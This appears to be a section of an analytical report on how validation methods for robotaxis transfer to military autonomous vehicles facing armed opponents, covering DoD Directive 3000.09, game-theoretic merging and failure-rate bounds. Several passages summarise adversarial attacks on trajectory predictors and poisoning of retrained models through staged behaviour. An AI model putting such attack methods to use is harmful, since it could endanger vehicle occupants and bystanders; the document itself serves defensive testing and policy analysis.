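A driver could also try to fool the prediction software by moving in an unusual way. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this on three predictors and three sets of recorded traffic. They used an optimisation program to find which changes of up to a metre in a car's past positions made the prediction worst. The average error rose by 167% and the endpoint error by 150%. In 62% of the attacks, the prediction was off by an average of more than half a lane's width.

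The researchers kept speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration within the normal range for the recordings, so a real car could in principle follow the altered paths. A person would struggle to drive them precisely enough, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could use software to control the car. Misleading the predictor for longer was harder. On one dataset, 54% of attacks on a single prediction exceeded the half-lane threshold, compared with 22% of those that had to mislead the predictor for three seconds.

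In one example, a car drove straight beside the automated vehicle, but the vehicle's software predicted that it would change lanes. The planner then commanded braking at 12 m/s², more than a dry road usually allows. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the attack on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator.

Their defences helped only partly. Training the predictors on randomly altered paths and smoothing the paths they received reduced the error under attack by 26%, but raised the error in normal traffic by 11%. Another defence smoothed only paths whose acceleration varied suspiciously. It caught 88% of misleading paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. Giving one predictor a map made it more accurate, both with and without an attack.

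Later in 2022, Cao, Xiao and colleagues used a model of how vehicles move to generate realistic misleading paths (*AdvDO*). These raised prediction errors by more than 50% on standard measures and 37% on measures related to planning. In simulation, the attacks could make an automated vehicle leave the road or hit another vehicle. Cao and colleagues reduced the effect with adversarial training, in which the predictor learns from misleading examples. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) combines this training with extra realistic examples to keep the predictor accurate in ordinary traffic.

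*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found 17 papers that directly addressed the problem. Most measured displacement errors, which, according to the survey, are not enough to show how an attack would affect the whole vehicle. Open-loop tests have the same weakness in ordinary traffic. Researchers have since tested how attacks change the vehicle's movement, including in the 2026 work on false shared-perception data described earlier.

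A manufacturer should still run closed-loop tests with paths calculated to mislead the vehicle, because an innocent driver may occasionally move in a similar way. But someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi doesn't need to calculate such a path, because they can stop it just as well by parking in front of it.

### What limits this behaviour in traffic

People who step out in front of a car risk their lives, often to save only a few seconds. Drivers who cut in risk injury and damage to their cars. In the table above, drivers left gaps of under 5 metres less often in front of Waymo vehicles than in front of human-driven ones, which is consistent with drivers avoiding these risks.

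The law and cameras discourage some people. In July 2026, police arrested a man accused of attacking a Waymo vehicle in East Hollywood. A bystander had filmed the attack (*LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026). But a recording helps only if the authorities are willing to act on it. In Denver, the district attorney's office declined to press charges because the eggs had caused no damage, though it was collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for another legal way to stop the man.

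Most people who interfere with driverless cars gain little beyond amusement, publicity or the satisfaction of protesting, and few coordinate. The mass booking shows how much more disruption a group can cause, but to repeat it every night, participants would have had to keep paying and risk losing their accounts. An organised armed opponent would have much more to gain and could plan for the expense and the loss of accounts.

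## Which assumptions fail against an armed opponent

The man who puts traffic cones around Waymo's vehicles in Denver delays them and costs the company about $2,000. An armed opponent may be willing to lose equipment or lives to stop a military vehicle, destroy it or make it hurt a bystander.

### What US defence policy asks for

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It calls for tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary watches how the system behaves and changes its own conduct in response.

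In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training "will ensure" this. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, since no test can ensure success against a method the opponent hasn't thought of yet. The new version also adds the words "realistic and practicable", which resemble "reasonably foreseeable" in the road standards. Somebody has to decide which countermeasures are practicable, and an opponent has good reason to look for one that the testers ruled out.

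The directive's definition of failure differs more sharply from road practice. It includes loss of function caused by jamming, decoys and spoofing (false signals), so a weapon that an enemy has fooled has failed. Some road calculations, by contrast, leave out collisions caused by other people's misconduct. The definition also states that reducing failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets", much as road rules forbid a vehicle to be so cautious that it blocks traffic.

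The directive's text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Later in September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described senior officials reviewing weapons before development and before fielding, as the 2023 text requires.

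Guidance on how to run the tests is also recent. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department added a guidebook on testing autonomous systems during development in 2025. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, describes the guidebook's subject as systems that act independently in "contested environments" and calls for repeated evaluation as their abilities grow. A manual on cyber testing followed in 2026 (Jamison, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). But the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the tools are still emerging.

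### Collisions, limits and rules

Validation for public roads assumes that other road users want to avoid a crash. A planner depends on this whenever it merges in a way that requires the driver behind to brake. An armed opponent may ram the vehicle, or send an unoccupied lorry at it without risking any of its own people. Against such an opponent, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees only that the vehicle won't run into the one ahead, provided the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than the assumed limit.

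An opponent can also break that limit, for instance with a mine that stops the lead vehicle instantly. In the earlier example at 72 km/h, a vehicle following 35 metres behind could not then stop in time, even on a dry road.

Engineers can instead take the limit from physics and assume that the vehicle ahead may stop instantly. The gap then becomes 68 metres, which makes a column of 20 lorries over 600 metres longer. Commanders may want wide gaps anyway, so that one explosion doesn't hit two lorries, but wide gaps also let other vehicles enter the column.

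Physical limits are much less useful for people on foot. A vehicle that allowed for a sprinter behind every wall would hardly move, and an opponent could hold it up with a dummy on a rope. If engineers set the software to ignore dummies, it will eventually ignore a person. Deciding how much to allow for therefore means deciding how much risk to civilians is acceptable to keep the vehicle moving, and engineers shouldn't make that decision alone.

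Traffic rules normally settle who goes first. They also give an opponent a way to control the vehicle, because a vehicle that obeys cones and red lights will obey the ones an opponent has put up. The law of war forbids fighters to kill or capture an enemy by pretending to be civilians, but designers can't assume that everyone complies. A military vehicle therefore needs some way to break a traffic rule, preferably with a person's permission, but the opponent may be jamming the radio link needed to send that permission.

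### Signals an opponent sends on purpose

A planner that watches whether another driver eases off assumes that the movement reflects the driver's real intention. In the earlier example, two independent signs of easing off raised the probability that a driver was willing to yield from 60% to 99%.

Now suppose that 5% of the drivers are opponents, who always ease off until the vehicle commits. The rest are willing or unwilling in the same proportions as before, and they ease off just as often.

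| Signs of easing off | Willing | Unwilling | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| One | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Two | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| Three | 85% | 0.1% | 15% |

The probability that the driver is willing never reaches the 97% that the vehicle needed before merging. It falls after the second sign, because perfectly consistent courtesy slightly raises the probability that the driver is an opponent. Waiting for more evidence, which worked well with ordinary drivers, now favours the opponent. A planner without "opponent" in its list of driver types would still calculate 99% and merge.

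False radio messages have a similar effect. Among honest senders, the main difficulty was that most alarms about false messages were wrong. If an opponent sent many false messages, a larger share of the alarms would be correct, so it will probably send a few consistent ones, such as a position that is always 3 metres off. It may also have captured radios whose certificates are still valid. As with road vehicles, the vehicle should meet its safety target with the radio switched off.

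Predictors also rely on people continuing to behave as they did in the recordings. Wood and Hamilton point out that military models benefit from retraining on current data from the war zone. Retraining helps with unfamiliar roads and vehicles, but the opponent produces some of that data. If the opponent's drivers give way for a month, the retrained predictor learns that such drivers yield, and they can stop yielding on the day of an attack. A validator could test for this by adding a small share of misleading encounters to the training data and checking how much the vehicle's choices change.

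### The merging game with the payoffs reversed

In the original merging game, both sides wanted to avoid a crash. Here the vehicle's payoffs are unchanged, but the opponent gains whatever the vehicle loses.

| | Opponent yields | Opponent goes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle goes | Vehicle 2, opponent −2 | Vehicle −100, opponent 100 |
| Vehicle yields | Vehicle −1, opponent 1 | Both 0 |

Neither side can safely stick to one choice. If the vehicle always went, the opponent would hit it every time. If the vehicle always yielded, the opponent would hold back too, and both would sit there. But if the opponent always held back, the vehicle could simply go. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable, and its best mixture is the one that leaves the other side with nothing to gain by changing. If the opponent yields with probability p and the vehicle goes with probability q:

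2p − 100(1 − p) = −p, so p = 100/103

−2q + (1 − q) = 100q, so q = 1/103

The opponent yields about 97% of the time, just often enough that the vehicle does equally badly whether it goes or waits. The vehicle should go only about once in 103 encounters. Both sides wait in 96% of encounters, and they crash in about one in 3,500. The vehicle is rarely damaged, but it makes little progress. The opponent can use the vehicle's caution to immobilise it and seldom has to risk a collision.

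Designers of road vehicles might penalise crashes more heavily to make the vehicles safer, but this makes it easier for an opponent to keep a vehicle stopped. If a crash is worth −10,000 to the vehicle and 10,000 to the opponent, the vehicle should go once in about 10,000 encounters. If the values are −10 and 10, which might suit a cheap lorry with nobody on board, it should go once in 13. An expendable vehicle is therefore harder to keep stopped, but the lower crash penalty also makes it more dangerous to civilians.

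The game still assigns only a small loss to waiting. Suppose a stationary vehicle comes under fire, so that waiting while the opponent holds back loses it 20 instead of 1. Its best strategy is then to go about one time in six. Even so, it crashes in 3% of encounters and loses about 16 on average.

It is a worst case for the opponent's payoffs to be exactly opposite to the vehicle's. Most opponents don't want to lose their own drivers, and an opponent that would lose more than it gained from a crash would yield, so the vehicle could go. But the planner can't observe the opponent's payoffs, and they change if the oncoming car has nobody inside.

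Random choices also complicate a safety case, since engineers want to repeat a test and get the same result. In this example they reduce the loss very little. A vehicle that never goes loses at most 1 per encounter, compared with an average of 0.97 for the best mixture. Changing the game would help much more, for example by giving the vehicle a second route, an escort, or a person who can look at the oncoming car and judge whether it is a threat.

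### A failure rate measured in traffic

Fleet statistics assume that dangerous situations arise by chance. Let P(s) be how often situation s comes up in ordinary traffic, and f(s) the probability that the vehicle fails in it. The failure rate that a fleet measures is:

Σ P(s) × f(s)

An opponent replaces P with frequencies of its own choosing, Q, so the rate becomes:

Σ Q(s) × f(s)

If the vehicle always fails in one situation, and an opponent can stage that situation at will, the probability of failure against that opponent can be 1, however low it is in ordinary traffic. Adding test miles makes the estimate for ordinary traffic more precise but puts no limit on the probability of failure against the opponent.

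The increase in the failure rate is limited only if something constrains the opponent. If the opponent can't make any situation more than M times as common as it is in traffic, the failure rate can't rise more than M-fold. In the side-road example, drivers pulled out in the last 19 metres about once in 100,000 encounters. Suppose the vehicle fails every time this happens and never otherwise. An opponent who can make these late pull-outs 1,000 times as common raises the failure rate to 1%, and one who can cause them at every junction raises it to 100%. If the opponent creates a situation that never occurs in traffic, such as dropping a dummy from a bridge, no finite M applies, so this reasoning sets no limit on the increase.

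The opponent still has to find the failure, which ordinary drivers would trigger once in 100,000 encounters on average. With a simulator and a stolen copy of the software, an opponent could do 100,000 random runs in under three hours, using 100 computers at ten seconds a run. A search guided by near-misses would probably need far fewer runs. Researchers used this kind of search in 2022 to find paths that mislead trajectory predictors. Even without the software, an opponent can watch the vehicles and learn what stops them, as people in San Francisco and Denver did with cones.

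Some failures are hard to cause deliberately, for instance because several vehicles must arrive within a tenth of a second of each other. For these, a low rate in traffic gives some protection. Validators should therefore ask how precisely someone would have to act to cause each known failure. Road safety cases have little reason to include this question.

### Stopping, and what the recordings miss

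An automated vehicle on the road stops when it can't continue safely. In combat, a stationary vehicle is an easier target. If an opponent needs a minute to direct fire at a known spot, a vehicle that has stopped there for a traffic cone will still be in place, while one moving at 50 km/h will be more than 800 metres away.

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't finish an attack within the limits its commander intended must break it off or ask an operator. Breaking off is a good fallback for a weapon because holding fire protects people who aren't targets. It helps the vehicle carrying the weapon less, because the vehicle also has to get away. That vehicle needs several fallbacks, such as reversing along a route it has just driven or following the vehicle ahead, and engineers have to test each one. An opponent will also try to make the vehicle choose the wrong fallback.

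Road validators have many recordings because nearly every robotaxi returns with its data. Military vehicles have fewer encounters with an opponent, and the worst of these may destroy the recorder. Suppose opponents attack 100 vehicles and destroy 20, and the army recovers recordings from the 80 survivors and five of the wrecks. The recordings show a loss rate of 6%, but the true rate is 20%, so an analyst has to start from a list of every vehicle that set out.

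A second problem is that the recordings that do come back show the methods opponents have used so far, and opponents tend to drop the ones that don't work.

### Repairing a fault before the opponent uses it again

A company that runs robotaxis often has time to repair a fault before anything triggers it. The fault behind Cruise's 2023 bus crash, for example, had been in the fleet for 70 days before anything did. An opponent who learned of such a fault could trigger it the same afternoon in every vehicle that passed.

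Suppose an opponent needs a days to find a new trick, and engineers then need r days to install a repair that works. If the opponent starts looking again only when the repair arrives, the fleet is exposed for r / (a + r) of the time. For an opponent who needs five days:

| Days to repair | Share of the time the fleet is exposed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 9 (as long as Zoox took in 2025) | 64% |
| 90 | 95% |

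Five days is a plausible assumption, since Wood and Hamilton report that militaries in Ukraine have adapted software, equipment and tactics within days. They add that testing an AI system for review can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next version. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the pace of innovation at the front in Ukraine also strains US policy on weapons reviews.

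Directive 3000.09 already provides for some of this. Testers must confirm that they can quickly reprogram a weapon's software with new data, and after a change they must check that critical safety features still work, using simulation where feasible. But if the department comes to expect substantially different countermeasures, an approved autonomous weapon may need a new senior review before development and another before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, which would arise every week if an opponent changed methods that often.

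Testing repairs less can reduce the time the fleet is exposed, but it also risks introducing new faults. Suppose a two-day repair works only half the time, so that engineers need four days on average to get one that works. The fleet is then exposed for 44% of the time, compared with 64% for a nine-day repair that always works. These figures cover only the faults that the opponent exploits. A hurried change can also introduce others, which for a weapon may include attacking the wrong people. Wood and Hamilton warn that small changes to a model's training data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

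Gallego (2026), a US senator, raised this concern in a letter to the defence secretary about any revision of the directive that compresses testing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his argument that the United States could lose its bases or the right to fly over a country after an accident involving allied forces or local civilians. Foreign adversaries would then have a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing such an accident. So an opponent may gain from weak testing as well as from slow repairs.

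Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review happens during development instead of after it. This should catch some faults before engineers build more versions on top of them. But companies could ignore the advice, so the department would still need reviewers who can refuse approval.

### Whether road methods transfer

Military programmes have good reason to borrow from road-vehicle validation. A vehicle's stopping distance and its chain from sensing to control are the same whoever steps in front of it. Directive 3000.09 also prescribes much the same sequence of work as road regulators do, with verification, realistic testing, monitoring in service and retesting after changes. Robotaxi companies have practised that sequence on public roads for years and have built large simulators for it. A vehicle that passes a stopped school bus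 or drives into floodwater is not ready for an ambush, and road tests are a cheap way to find such faults, since most of what a military vehicle does on most days is ordinary driving.

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes reflects the behaviour of the surrounding traffic as well as the vehicles, though it is easily mistaken for a property of the vehicles alone. A commander who relied on such a figure against an armed opponent would be expecting protection that nobody has tested.

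Road validation can also reward behaviour that an opponent can exploit. Stopping for anyone who steps out, obeying every cone and behaving predictably all make a vehicle better in traffic, so a new release might improve on every road score while becoming easier to trap. This problem seems to deserve more attention than the misleading statistics, because adding a warning to the results doesn't fix it.

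The need for secrecy also makes weak assumptions harder to find. A military developer that published its safety-case method, as Waymo has, and included how hard it assumes the vehicle ahead may brake, would show its opponents what to try, but keeping all this secret would exclude most of the critics who might spot a weak assumption.

The validation procedures mostly transfer to a setting with an armed opponent, because they are ways of writing down assumptions and checking them. But the probabilities would have to be estimated again, because they partly reflect other road users' wish to avoid a crash.

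| Part of road validation | What to keep | What to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions | A written limit for each behaviour | Limits taken from traffic, with what the opponent can physically do and afford |
| Safety case | A structured argument with evidence | Claims about average rates, with claims about how much effort a failure would take to cause |
| Closed-loop tests | Simulated road users who react | Agents that imitate traffic, with agents and people who try to beat the vehicle |
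| Incident reports | Prompt reports that give the software version | Reports of crashes only, with reports that include failed attacks and missing vehicles |
| Monitoring | Counting encounters as well as failures | Fixed review dates, with reviews whenever the opponent's methods change |

The change to closed-loop testing is probably the most important. Software can search for movements that make the vehicle fail, but it finds only what the simulator can represent, so human teams should also attack real vehicles on a test range, each with the same budget and time. If ten teams each spend a week and none finds a failure it can repeat, the developer can be 95% confident that a similar team would have less than a 26% chance of finding one in a week. This claim is weaker than those made for road vehicles, and a better-equipped opponent might still succeed, but it does cover deliberate attacks.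 Teams from the developer's own company may miss the same weaknesses the developer missed, so people with recent experience of the opponent would be better.

### Convoys among civilians

Some military driving is similar to civilian driving. A supply convoy on a public road mostly meets commuters, cyclists and children, who want to avoid a crash. For these encounters, the developer should use the validation methods for civilian road vehicles almost unchanged, including calibrated predictions and comparison with a careful driver. It should also collect local recordings of people meeting convoys, since they may behave differently around a column of army lorries than around a taxi.

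Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the lorries, and a developer can't rely on it to make anyone examine how an unarmed convoy treats other road users. The directive would apply if a lorry carried a gun that could select targets. But the gun wouldn't need the senior review if it only defended the lorries against objects such as drones and an operator supervised it.

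The few opponents on such a road are hard to identify. Suppose one approaching car in 10,000 has a hostile driver, and the convoy's software detects 90% of these cars and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10,000 cars, it flags about 100 civilians and, on average, 0.9 opponents, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. The convoy must therefore respond to alarms in ways that do not harm civilians, such as leaving more room, changing route or asking a person to look.

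An opponent may also want the convoy to hit a civilian. The Office of Senator Gallego asked whether the Department of Defense had assessed efforts to cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents to undermine US basing rights. A driverless lorry that killed a child could serve the same purpose. Making a convoy more aggressive so that nobody can block it would make such a crash easier to arrange.
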